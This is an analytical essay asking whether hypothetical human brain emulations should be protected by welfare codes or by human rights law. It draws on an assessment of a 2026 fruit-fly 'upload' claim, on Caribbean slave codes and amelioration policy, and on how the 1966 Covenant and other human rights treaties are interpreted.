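# Should human brain emulations be protected by animal-style welfare codes or by human rights law?

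## What a human brain emulation would be, and the two kinds of protection

A human brain emulation would be software that reproduces the working of one particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. The technical literature on the idea dates from *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom recognized that, unlike any earlier mind, an emulation could be copied and backed up.

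A human brain emulation would be software running on a computer that someone else controls. Law has two familiar ways of protecting a being in someone else's power. Animal welfare codes set standards that keepers must meet, while human rights law gives people rights that they can claim, waive and enforce for themselves. Neither quite suits an emulated human adult, who would depend on her keeper as heavily as a caged animal does but could argue with her keeper as well as any other adult. The technology does not exist yet, but lawmakers can already consider which kind of protection she should have.

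### From a living brain to a running model

"Emulation" is a narrower term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey that leaves ethics and consciousness aside, calls a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

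Building an emulation takes four steps. First, researchers record the living brain at work, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators under a microscope, and sometimes switch chosen neurons on or off to see the effect. They later use these recordings to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. Second, they map the brain's wiring down to individual synapses. They preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Third, modellers turn this map (a "connectome") into equations. In the simplest versions, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold; more elaborate ones track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Finally, researchers connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, which sends it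 sensory signals and moves in response to its output.

Present methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so a person would be dead before her emulation first ran and could not speak on its behalf.

Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In 2025, complete wiring maps existed for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies, and teams were still correcting maps of the larval zebrafish. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Large computer clusters have run models approaching the human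 brain in size, but these models used simplified cells, and there was no synapse-level map of a human brain to base them on. No one knows which details a faithful emulation needs. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits may all matter.

Maps of the fly's nervous system have since improved. In June 2026, Nature published one that adds its connections to the body. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson says earlier maps were something like a brain in a vat. A full map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far.

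### The fly of March 2026

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claims to have gone much further. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, presented a simulated insect as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The company hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years and, some day, people.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system in much more careful terms. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and some 50 million connections. Virtual sugar or dust excites the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, after which the software reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. The software converts these readings into simple instructions (go forward,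 turn, groom) for controllers in the simulated body, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the loop starts again. The walking controllers had learned their gait beforehand by imitating real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly brain signals should affect movement. The model does not learn, and it has little or nothing in the way of hunger or hormones. Even the visual activity displayed prominently in the video has little effect on what the fly does.

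Most neuroscientists who commented in public rejected the word "uploaded", and their main complaint was that the body does the work. In a real fly some 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model contains none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the point with a thought experiment: replace the whole brain model with a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. The biologist Bing Wen Brunton made it with a real experiment. Her group connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network, by trial and reward, to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus adds that a random network might have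 done as well as Eon's. (The article has Eon using the same kind of reward training, whereas Eon's own post describes imitation and hand-set links. Turaga's doubt survives either way, since in both versions something other than the brain model supplies the gait.)

The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also criticises the demonstration, comparing the connectome in it to a switch that triggers ready-made routines. The foundation also asks whether the model carries the memories of any individual fly. It does not, and a human emulation without an individual's memories would be a generic brain rather than anyone in particular. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon had never explained the 91 per cent figure. Philip Shiu, Eon's head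 of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey, conceded to The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

The claim that this was an upload therefore fails. The demonstration does show that a wiring map with very crude cells can select among a few fly-like behaviours, which is interesting but very far from emulating a person.

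### Assuming that somebody is there

Andregg also told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". After the September map appeared, hobbyists connected it to video games and some onlookers worried about torture. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His view is more convincing than Andregg's, because a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out the synapses' exact strength, their delays and the cells' electrical properties, so the rest of any model that runs on it is mostly guesswork.

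Whether a human emulation is conscious decides whether there is anyone to protect. A host that switches off an unconscious program may upset the relatives, but it doesn't harm the program. This report therefore assumes that the emulation is conscious and has its original's adult capacity to reason, choose and speak, and it calls such a being an "emulated person". Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think this assumption is true of any sufficiently faithful copy, because on their view a mind depends on the right computation and could run on silicon as well as on cells. They even count emulation as survival, comparable to waking from a coma. But they offer these views tentatively, and mostly as a list of propositions with little argument.

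There are serious reasons to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Ned Block pointed out a year later that a machine could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, so fluent talk proves little. That worry has less force against an emulation, which by definition copies the brain's inner workings as well as its talk. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, and its proponents conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever software it ran. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows consciousness to vary independently of what a mind can do. Feelings may also need a heart, a gut and hormones. Even if the emulation were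 conscious, it might not be the same person as the woman whose brain was copied. This matters less for protection than it seems to, since a new person with inherited memories could suffer and object just as well.

### What a host can do

An emulated person depends on her host, meaning whoever controls the hardware, more completely than a prisoner depends on a guard, because she stops the moment the host stops running her. The host may be a company, a state or another person. It can save a stored state, which is a record from which it can restart her later. Suspension stops her but keeps that record, while deletion destroys the record too. The host can also use the record to start a second copy of her, or a thousand, each with the same memories and the same belief that she owns the original's flat and bank account. It can run her slowly, so that a year passes outside while she lives through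 a week. It can also edit her, and Andregg lists "editable" among the attractions of a future human upload but doesn't mention who would do the editing.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that a host could imprison, copy, manipulate or kill a digital mind entirely inside a computer, where outsiders might not see it. They suggest something like child protection services, with power to inspect private hardware. They also warn against relying too much on consent. They think nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it, but a maker could design a mind to agree. If the market wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could also copy itself until its copies formed an exploited underclass. Later theories of emulations' vulnerability start from this kind of power over them.

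### Welfare codes, human rights and four questions

A welfare code is a set of standards for the condition in which a custodian must keep a dependent being. A custodian is someone who has both power over the being and a duty to look after it. The best-known welfare code is Britain's Five Freedoms of 1979, which include freedom from hunger and from pain. Andregg made a small welfare code when he promised his fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". He decided what the fly needs, took on the duty to provide it, and will judge whether he has succeeded.

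A human right is a claim that a person has against a state because she is a human being. Ordinarily she can invoke it herself, decline to use it, or take it to court. The difference from a welfare code matters when what someone wants is not what is good for her. A vet can give a dog a life-saving blood transfusion without its agreement, but a doctor whose adult patient understands the danger and refuses one must respect her refusal, even if she dies as a result.

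Protective regimes of either kind, and the mixtures of the two, differ in their answers to four questions.

1. Who decides what happens to the protected being: the being itself, its custodian, or some third party?
2. What may the decider trade off against its interests? Money, convenience, scientific knowledge and the safety of others are all candidates.
3. May anyone end its life, and on what grounds?
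4. Who can enforce the rules when the custodian breaks them?

Suppose a company that hosts an emulated person wants to suspend her for a month, until computing prices fall. It will keep her stored state and restart her on the thirty-first day, and she will not notice the gap. She objects because her father is ill, she has work to finish, and she does not trust the company to restart her.

If only an animal-style welfare code protects her, the company decides whether to suspend her. It treats her objection as a sign of distress and weighs that against the money saved. The suspension itself involves no hunger, pain or fear, and the company could prevent the distress by not telling her beforehand. If she has a right against suspension, her refusal stands unless the company can show a legal ground for overriding it, and a lower electricity bill seems a weak ground. But keeping her running costs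 money every hour, and her right does not by itself mean that this particular company must pay. She or the state might have to pay instead.

The company will add that a pause is not a death, which is true as long as somebody keeps the stored state and intends to run it. If the company goes bankrupt on day twenty of a month-long pause, the emulation may never run again. An inspector who checks the condition of running emulations will find nothing wrong with one that has stopped.

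Enforcement is harder still, because she can complain only while she is running. Either she gets an order before the pause begins, or someone outside must have the power to act for her during it. The company also controls the channel she would use to call a lawyer. It could even restart her from a state saved before she heard of the plan, so she would not remember objecting.

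## Slave codes from 1661 to abolition: laws that protected people and kept them owned

Legislators have written welfare codes for human adults before. From the 1660s, governments with colonies in the Caribbean set by law what owners had to provide for the people they enslaved and how far owners could hurt them. Enslaved people could reason and object as well as their owners, yet the codes mostly imposed duties on owners and gave the enslaved very few rights.

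### Barbados, 1661

The Barbados assembly passed the first comprehensive slave code in an English colony. The governor, Humphrey Walrond, had drafted it with his council, but the first assembly he presented it to rejected it. According to Slavery Law & Power's *The Barbados Code*, he dismissed that assembly and called another, which passed the code and five other acts. Lawmakers in Jamaica, Antigua and South Carolina later borrowed from the code.

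The online archive Slavery and Freedom Laws prints all 23 clauses of the 1661 code. In the preamble, the legislators complained that English law had no rule for governing slaves. They wrote that they would not leave slaves to the "Arbitrary cruel and outrageous wills" of bad men, but would protect them "as wee doo many other goods and chattles", and somewhat further because slaves were men.

In practice it went hardly any further. Clause 3 entitled enslaved men to drawers and caps once a year, and enslaved women to petticoats. No clause obliged a master to feed anybody. Only the provost marshal, who jailed captured runaways, had a duty to provide food, and he had to answer to the owner if a prisoner starved in his custody.

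The fines, which offenders paid in sugar, followed the owner's loss much more closely than the victim's. A man who wantonly killed his own slave owed the treasury 3,000 pounds of sugar. If he killed someone else's, he owed the owner double the slave's value and the treasury a further fine. If a slave died while being punished for running away or for some other offence against the master, no one was liable. But a colonist who kept another owner's runaway owed that owner 10,000 pounds, more than three times the fine for wantonly killing his own slave.

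### The Code Noir, 1685

*The Code Noir* imposed a much fuller set of duties on masters in the French islands. Every week a master had to give each slave aged ten or over two and a half jars of cassava flour, or three cassavas weighing at least two and a half pounds each, together with two pounds of salt beef or three of fish. Weaned children under ten were owed half. Masters could not substitute cane brandy for food, or give slaves a free day to feed themselves instead of providing rations. They also had to give each slave two canvas outfits a year, or the cloth to make them.

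Article 27 required masters to go on feeding and nursing people who were too old or ill to work, whether or not the illness was curable. If a master abandoned them, the hospital took them in and charged him six sols a day for each person.

Masters could chain slaves and beat them with rods or straps whenever they thought the slaves deserved it. They could not torture or mutilate slaves, and those who did could have them confiscated. This limit did not apply to the king's courts. A runaway who stayed away for a month had his ears cut off. For a second escape his hamstring was cut, and for a third he was put to death. Under Article 43, officials had to prosecute masters who killed a slave, but they could release an absolved master without a royal pardon.

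Article 26 of the Code Noir let slaves whose masters failed to feed or clothe them report this to the king's attorney, who would prosecute the master at no cost to them. But under article 30, judges could use a slave's testimony only to help them investigate, not as proof or even as grounds for a presumption, so a slave's own account of his hunger could not prove his complaint. Slaves also could not be parties to a lawsuit, although article 31, in the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir"*, still required the prosecution of crimes against them.

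The Code Noir also treated slaves as part of an estate, which heirs divided equally among themselves. Libraires Associez's *Code Noir*, a Paris collection of 1743, lists a ruling of 1705 that slaves in America were *meubles*, movable property like furniture. That is hard to reconcile with other articles, which barred creditors and sellers from separating a husband, wife and young children who had the same master. Above all, a master could free a slave by a simple deed, and the freed person then had the same rights as someone born free. The king evidently did not think that a slave's nature ruled out having rights.

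### Amelioration: better rations, the same owners

By the 1790s British abolitionists were pressing Parliament to end the slave trade. In April 1797 the House of Commons instead adopted a proposal from Charles Ellis, an MP and plantation owner, to ask the colonial assemblies to improve conditions for enslaved people so that their population would grow without the trade. Historians call this policy "amelioration". The Leeward Islands legislature responded in 1798 with a long act, also transcribed in Slavery and Freedom Laws, parts of which resemble a modern farm-assurance manual.

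Owners had to give each slave nine pints of corn or beans a week, or a listed equivalent such as twenty pounds of yams, plus a pound and a quarter of salt fish. The fine for each omission was ten shillings per slave. Owners also had to keep a sick-house and employ a doctor by the year, and they could give pregnant women only light work from the fifth month. Outside harvest time, the working day could not start before five in the morning or end after seven at night, and it had to include two and a half hours of breaks. A coroner had to hold an inquest if a slave died suddenly without having seen a doctor. Anyone who murdered a slave was to stand trial as if the victim had been white.

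But the legislators accommodated the owner. He kept an "absolute and uncontrollable right" to divide the total ration among his slaves as he liked, provided that the old and sick got a full share. On most of the islands he could reduce the total by a fifth during weeks of cane cutting or sugar making. He certified his own compliance by swearing an oath once a year. A justice of the peace could investigate a report of cruelty if he found it probable, and on a small plantation island he was likely to know the accused. A court that convicted an owner could take the victim from him, but it then sold her to somebody else and paid the proceeds to the owner's creditors or, if he had none, to the owner.

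Clause 41 dealt with planters who were too deep in debt to buy food for their slaves. Merchants would not sell to them on credit, so the legislature gave the merchants first claim on the slaves who ate the food if the bill went unpaid.

The British government took the lead in 1823, when the Commons resolved to improve the slaves' condition with a view to their eventual freedom. Ministers began with Trinidad because it had no elected assembly to object. The draft order that George Canning laid before Parliament, printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 March 1824*, confirmed and strengthened the office of protector and guardian of slaves. The protector could not own plantation slaves and had to attend court on behalf of slaves. The order banned overseers from carrying whips in the fields, banned the flogging of women, and limited men to 25 lashes in a day. A flogging had to take place at least 24 hours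 after the offence and before a free witness. Managers had to record punishments in a book and swear to a copy every quarter.

Article 21 partly addressed the problem of testimony. If a slave came to court with fresh scars and told a consistent and probable story, the owner had to prove that the punishment had been lawful or that he had taken no part in it. But the order's other rules still limited slaves' testimony. A slave could testify only after a clergyman had certified that he understood an oath, and never in a civil case that directly concerned his owner or in a trial where a white person faced the death penalty.

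The order also let slaves own property, save money at five per cent interest and buy their freedom. If an owner refused to sell or asked too much, appraisers would set the price. On the same day Canning presented a royal proclamation to colonies where some slaves believed that the king had already freed them. In it, George IV declared that slaves would be "undeserving of our protection" if they failed to submit entirely to the laws and obey their masters.

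### What happened to people who complained

Berbice, in what is now Guyana, had an unusually good system for hearing complaints. The British had kept the Dutch office of fiscal, whose holder heard slaves' grievances, and from 1826 a protector heard them too. The historian Trevor Burnard, in *Hearing Slaves Speak*, selected 92 cases brought between 1819 and 1832. He reads them as evidence of a moral economy, meaning enslaved people's ideas of what they and their owners owed each other. Some walked a long way to complain, and risked arrest if they travelled without a pass.

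They seldom won. Protectors dismissed 107 of 142 complaints about illness, injury, childbirth and work from British Caribbean colonies in the 1820s and 1830s. Twenty-one led to a fine (usually around £10), an indictment or a referral to a higher authority, and the other fourteen have no recorded outcome. These figures cover only health-related cases, and protectors sometimes reprimanded the owner even when they dismissed a complaint. Still, Akinkunmi's close study of eleven women's cases from Berbice and neighbouring Demerara-Essequibo, *They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood* (2022), also found that officials "overwhelmingly sided" with owners and managers.

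In March 1819 four nursing mothers from the Gelderland plantation told the fiscal that they could not weed as fast as the others with babies on their backs. Their manager had whipped two of them after they stopped to breastfeed. The fiscal visited the plantation, decided that they were exaggerating and dismissed the case. Ten years later Jacoba and four other women complained about a manager named Rush, who had them carrying crushed cane from three in the morning until nine at night and had locked them up when they refused to go on. The protector fined Rush a thousand guilders for inflicting two punishments on the same day, which the slave ordinance prohibited, but did not penalise him for the eighteen-hour shifts.

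Akinkunmi also shows that managers who could no longer whip women used the stocks and solitary confinement in a "dark room" instead. Two months after giving birth, Lydia spent every night for three weeks there because she could not finish her weeding, and her milk soured while she was kept from her baby. Officials generally sent complainants back to the people they had accused, and sometimes punished the women. In 1828, a manager brought three women from the Sandvoort plantation before the protector for insubordination. They explained why they had refused the work, and the protector sentenced them to solitary confinement.

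### State v. Mann: why an owner might need absolute power

In *State v. Mann* (1829), Judge Thomas Ruffin of North Carolina argued that courts could not review a master's treatment of his slave without undermining slavery. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia for a year from her owner, Elizabeth Jones. When Lydia ran from a punishment, Mann shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of battery, but Ruffin reversed the conviction.

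Mann's prosecutor had compared masters with parents and teachers, who may use force within limits. Ruffin replied that parents and teachers use force for the child's benefit, whereas slavery exists for the master's profit. He argued that nobody can persuade an enslaved person that she has a natural duty to work all her life for someone else's gain, so she will obey only if the master has "uncontrolled authority over the body". If courts began to weigh each punishment, she would learn that she could appeal against her master, and he would gradually lose his authority. A hirer also wants her work, so he needs the same power as an owner. Ruffin admitted that everyone must reject this power as a moral principle, but he thought that it followed from slavery and that only the legislature could change it.

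The ruling was narrower than its language suggested. According to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, it covered only non-fatal violence, and Lydia's owner could still sue Mann for damages. A master who killed a slave could still be indicted, as Ruffin himself confirmed ten years later.

Ruffin's factual claim was too strong, because slavery in Berbice and Trinidad continued for years while officials heard appeals against masters. It continued partly because those officials rejected most of the appeals. But Ruffin did see a real conflict, since an owner whose slaves can regularly win against him in court has lost much of what he paid for.

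### Did amelioration prepare for abolition or postpone it?

Historians disagree about this. Christa Dierksheide's *Amelioration and Empire* (2014) portrays reforming slaveholders as believers in gradual progress who offered a milder slavery as an alternative to ending it. The Leeward act fits her account well. It began with a planter's motion, and its drafters wanted more births on the plantations so that they could eventually do without the slave trade, but they did not propose to end slavery.

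The argument that amelioration led toward freedom relies mainly on the reforms after 1823. The Commons had named freedom as the eventual aim, and the Trinidad order let enslaved people own property, marry without the owner's consent and buy their freedom. Burnard (2018) connects the fiscal's office in Berbice with a developing ideology of "protection" for non-white people. On that view, the state was intervening between owner and slave well before it abolished slavery.

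Both accounts are probably right about different laws. While planters wrote the rules, amelioration bought them time. Once officials who answered to London were collecting punishment records and hearing complaints, it weakened the owners' claim that what they did on their own land was their own business. It also raised hopes, as the king's irritated proclamation shows. But none of these codes set a date for slavery to end, and better treatment did not add up to freedom by itself. That took a separate Act of Parliament in 1833, and in its preamble, reprinted in Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies*, Parliament promised "reasonable compensation" to the owners. (Animal-rights writers who call themselves abolitionists later drew a similar lesson about humane farming.)

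### An emulated worker and her host

Suppose a company owns the stored state of an emulated bookkeeper and the hardware she runs on. The hosting industry adopts a welfare code that guarantees her a pleasant virtual flat, eight hours' rest and freedom from pain. She cannot leave, and the company sells her work.

The slave codes suggest where a welfare code for emulations would fail. Hosts would know the most about running costs and would have a lot of influence over the drafting, so the code would probably let a host slow an emulation down when computing is expensive, an exception like the one-fifth cut at harvest. If the host rented her out by the hour, the customer would want the same control over her that Mann claimed over Lydia. An unpaid electricity supplier might ask for first claim on her stored state, as the Leeward merchants had on the people they fed. She might be able to buy her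 freedom, but if the price were her market value, it would rise with her skill.

A court would also have reason to doubt an emulated person's testimony, because her host could have altered her memory. That is a better reason than Louis XIV's judges had for discounting a slave's evidence, which was her status, but the doubt would still favour the host. A remedy could be modelled on Article 21 of the Trinidad order. If she gives a consistent account of mistreatment, the host should have to disprove it with records it could not have changed, and should lose the case if it has none. While suspended, she would need someone else to complain for her, but only one of the 66 health complaints in Demerara-Essequibo between 1831 and 1834 came from anyone other than the victim.

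The analogy breaks down because the men who made and enforced slave law knew that slaves were human. The Barbados assembly called slaves men in the same sentence in which it compared them to goods. Louis XIV had them baptised, and Ruffin conceded that even the dullest slave must know that no natural duty bound him to such labour. More evidence of slaves' humanity would not have changed these men's laws. A legislature faced with the first human emulation might genuinely not know whether it was conscious. A welfare code would then be a reasonable precaution, which the Barbados code never was. That justification ends once the legislature accepts that the emulation is conscious and has an adult's mind, although hosts would have an obvious interest in keeping the question open.

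The bookkeeper's original may also have agreed to the arrangement before her brain was scanned, whereas slavers seized people or claimed them from birth. It is doubtful that the original's signature could bind the copy, particularly under modern bans on forced labour. A host also has less need of violence than a slave master did. Ruffin thought masters needed force because a slave's will would always resist, but a host that can edit the will could obey every limit on punishment and still get perfect submission.

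The bookkeeper would still need a host after being freed, whereas a person who left a plantation could grow food or work for wages and no longer needed a master to survive. The Leeward legislators faced a similar problem when owners avoided feeding slaves who were too old or sick to work by "freeing" them. The legislators made any owner who did this deposit £300 with the treasury, and the interest supported the freed person for life. The bookkeeper would need similar support from her first day of freedom, however fit for work she was, unless she could earn enough to pay for her own computing.

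## Human rights treaties since 1948: does "human being" include an emulation?

The legislatures that wrote the slave codes could rewrite them at will, and enslaved people had no higher law to invoke. After the Second World War, governments tried to put some protections, including freedom from slavery, beyond the reach of ordinary legislation. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty, but over the next two decades states put most of its contents into binding treaties. If an emulated bookkeeper could rely on those treaties, she would have a legal protection against her host that no enslaved person in Berbice had. Whether she can depends largely on the meaning of "human being", which the drafters did not define.

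### The words the drafters chose

Article 1 of the Declaration states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and have "reason and conscience". Article 6 gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. An emulated person by definition has an adult's power to reason and choose, but she was born only if the original person's birth counts as hers.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) binds the states that ratify it. Article 2 requires them to respect and ensure the rights of "all individuals" within their territory and jurisdiction, without distinction on grounds such as race, sex or birth. Article 6 gives "every human being" an inherent right to life. Under articles 7 and 8, "no one" may be subjected to torture, medical or scientific experiments without free consent, slavery, servitude or forced labour. Article 16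 again promises "everyone" recognition before the law.

The drafters probably varied these words for style. A literal-minded judge could still conclude from the difference that nobody may torture or enslave the bookkeeper, because she is an individual, but that her host may delete her, because she is not a human being.

Article 1(2) of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) defines "person" as every human being. The Inter-American Court relied on that clause in a 2016 advisory opinion when it held that companies have no rights of their own under the Convention. The European Convention (1950) protects "everyone", or *toute personne* in French, and defines neither term. Companies have used it successfully to defend their freedom of expression, and its first protocol gives property rights to every "natural or legal person". So the European text already covers some rights holders that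 are not human. But a company holds only the rights that make sense for a company, and no court has found that a company has a right to life.

### What the bookkeeper would gain

If a court read the Covenant to include her, she would decide most of what happens to her. Article 7 would stop her host from testing edits to her memory without her free consent, and article 8 would stop it from forcing her to work. Her host could no longer justify either by citing the cost of electricity. Even in a public emergency, when states may suspend many Covenant rights, article 4 forbids them to suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or recognition as a person.

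If an emulation counts as a human being, deleting her would be a killing, which article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids when it is arbitrary. The Covenant lets states that keep the death penalty use it for the most serious crimes. Suspending her is harder to classify. It looks more like detention than death, and article 9 bans arbitrary detention, but the drafters were thinking of prisoners who remain conscious.

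She could also enforce these rights herself. States must provide an effective remedy, and many have accepted a protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's monitoring body, after domestic courts have denied them a remedy. But the Covenant imposes its duties on states, so she would depend on her state to restrain a private host. A state also owes those duties only to people under its jurisdiction, and a host could move her to a foreign server before she filed a complaint.

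The ban on slavery can't settle whether human rights treaties protect an emulation. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a *person* over whom someone exercises the powers of an owner. A host plainly exercises those powers over the emulation it runs, just as it does over its printers, but this is slavery only if the emulation is a person.

### The Vienna rules, applied to an emulation

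The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how to interpret a treaty. Under article 31, an interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, reads them in context, which includes the preamble, and considers the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of later practice that shows the parties' agreement on a meaning. Under article 32, drafting records may confirm this reading, or determine the meaning if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

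In *How far can you go?* (2025), the international law scholar Yuval Shany sorts these methods by whether they are evidence of the language that states agreed on, the intention their drafters shared, or the expectations the parties may legitimately have of the treaty as time passes. He adds that courts quite commonly look only at the language.

In ordinary speech a human being is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, a living animal with a body. An emulated person has a human mind but no living body. Until now nobody has had to say whether the mind or the body matters, because they have always come together. The French text of the Covenant, which is as authoritative as the English, attributes the right to life to *la personne humaine*, a phrase that slightly emphasises the person over the organism. Still, most people who met the bookkeeper today would probably say that she used to be a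 human being. The ordinary meaning therefore counts against her, though it doesn't quite exclude her.

The context supports the same conclusion. The Covenant has provisions on pregnant women, on marriage between men and women, and on registering children immediately after birth. Its preamble refers to "all members of the human family". These provisions show that the drafters had creatures with bodies in mind. They are weaker evidence that protection requires a body, since men, who can't be pregnant, and people who never marry still have the right to life.

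Her strongest argument is from the Covenant's purpose. According to its preamble, the rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". "Inherent" matters because a state could withdraw a dignity it had conferred, which the drafters wanted to prevent. They never explained where the dignity comes from. Delegates in 1948 argued over whether article 1 of the Universal Declaration should mention God or nature, and they left both out so that governments with different philosophies could all accept it. Article 1 therefore omits the belief that human beings were created with a particular nature, to which Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, traces the older American understanding of natural rights.

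That leaves two readings of dignity. On the first, people have it because they can reason, judge right from wrong and direct their own lives, all of which an emulated person can do. On the second, people have it because they belong to the human family, whatever their abilities. Lawyers generally prefer the second reading, with good reason. The treaties fully protect newborn babies and disabled adults who can't reason, and a court that made reasoning the test would exclude them while protecting emulated people.

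But a court could treat species membership as sufficient for human rights without treating it as necessary. Every human organism would keep its rights, and an emulated person would qualify through her ability to reason. The practical objection is that the makers of other software will then claim that their products can reason too, and courts would need a way to tell a copied human mind from a good imitation of one.

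Later practice gives her very little support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an article on legal infrastructure for autonomous systems, reports that no legal system has yet given personhood to any AI. But legal systems haven't taken a position on emulations, which don't exist, and the lack of a position doesn't amount to an agreement between the parties. A few American states have passed laws against AI personhood, but these are evidence only of what legislators think in one of the Covenant's more than 170 parties.

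The drafters considered who counts as a "human being". Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, objected that some governments would take the phrase "all men" in a draft of the Declaration to exclude women, and the final text has "all human beings". In 1957 five states proposed that the Covenant should protect life from the moment of conception, but the drafting committee rejected this by 31 votes to 20, with 17 abstentions. Nobody appears to have raised machines, but Mehta's amendment does show the drafters choosing a broader term when a word seemed to leave somebody out.

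### Women at night, and other things nobody thought of

The best precedent for including the bookkeeper is a 1932 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice on a 1919 labour convention that banned the employment of women at night in industry. The convention's drafters had been thinking about manual workers, but by the early 1930s more women were working as engineers and managers, and governments disagreed about whether the ban covered them. The court held, by six votes to five, that it did cover women managers. The majority reasoned that general words apply to a case within their ordinary meaning, even if nobody thought of that case when the treaty was made.

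Later courts have gone beyond this. In 2009 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether *comercio* in a treaty of 1858 included carrying tourists on a river. It held that when states use a generic term in a treaty with no end date, they should normally expect its meaning to change. The European Court of Human Rights, which calls its Convention a "living instrument", decided a closer case in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002). The Convention gives "men and women" the right to marry. The court refused to assume that biology alone still determined who was a man or a woman, and found for Christine Goodwin, a transsexual woman whom British law treated as male. A lawyer for the bookkeeper would argue that if judges can loosen the biological meaning of "woman", they can do the same for "human".

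There are good answers to each of these. The night-work rule applies only to facts that the ordinary meaning is already broad enough to cover. Everyone agreed that the managers were women, but whether the bookkeeper is a human being is in dispute, so the rule can't help her until she has won on ordinary meaning. Goodwin's case was about which category of human being she belonged to, and no one doubted that she had rights.

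Shany's examples of successful "dynamic" interpretation have the same limitation, because they all gave more rights to existing holders. Courts and committees have extended the right to equality to cover sexual orientation, the right to privacy in the home to cover air pollution and forced evictions, and freedom of conscience to cover refusing military service. Shany points out that drafters of human rights treaties often chose elastic words such as "arbitrary" or "inhuman treatment" so that later interpreters could adjust their meaning. Those words concern what states must do. It is much less clear that the drafters also meant "human being", which determines who holds the rights, to be elastic.

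Another objection is that a treaty binds states because they agreed to it. Shany quotes the International Court's warning that rights do not exist "merely because it might seem desirable that they should". Governments that never expected to owe software anything could reasonably say that a court had changed what they agreed to, and some would refuse to comply.

As the treaties are now worded, the case against including emulations is stronger under the American Convention and article 6 of the Covenant, where the words "human being" define who is protected. The arguments are more evenly balanced under the European Convention, because "everyone" could include an emulation much more easily and the Strasbourg court is used to updating its interpretation of the treaty. But its judges would still look for some sign that European governments were moving towards including emulations.

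### Embryos and the edge of "person"

Courts have been cautious about applying these words to borderline cases. In 1991 a doctor in Lyon confused two patients called Vo. He tried to remove a contraceptive coil from the wrong one, who was pregnant, and she lost the pregnancy. France's highest court held that this could not be homicide. In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court declined to decide in the abstract whether the unborn child was a person with a right to life. It left the question to each state, because European states disagreed about when life begins. It held by fourteen votes to three that France had not broken the Convention either way, because Vo could have sued the hospital for damages.

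The judges in this case thought that states could agree that an embryo or foetus belongs to the human race. They said that its capacity to become a person called for protection in the name of human dignity, without making it a "person" with a right to life. So belonging to the species was not enough by itself to give it that right. This weakens the claim that the treaties are about species membership, though it falls well short of showing that someone outside the species can qualify.

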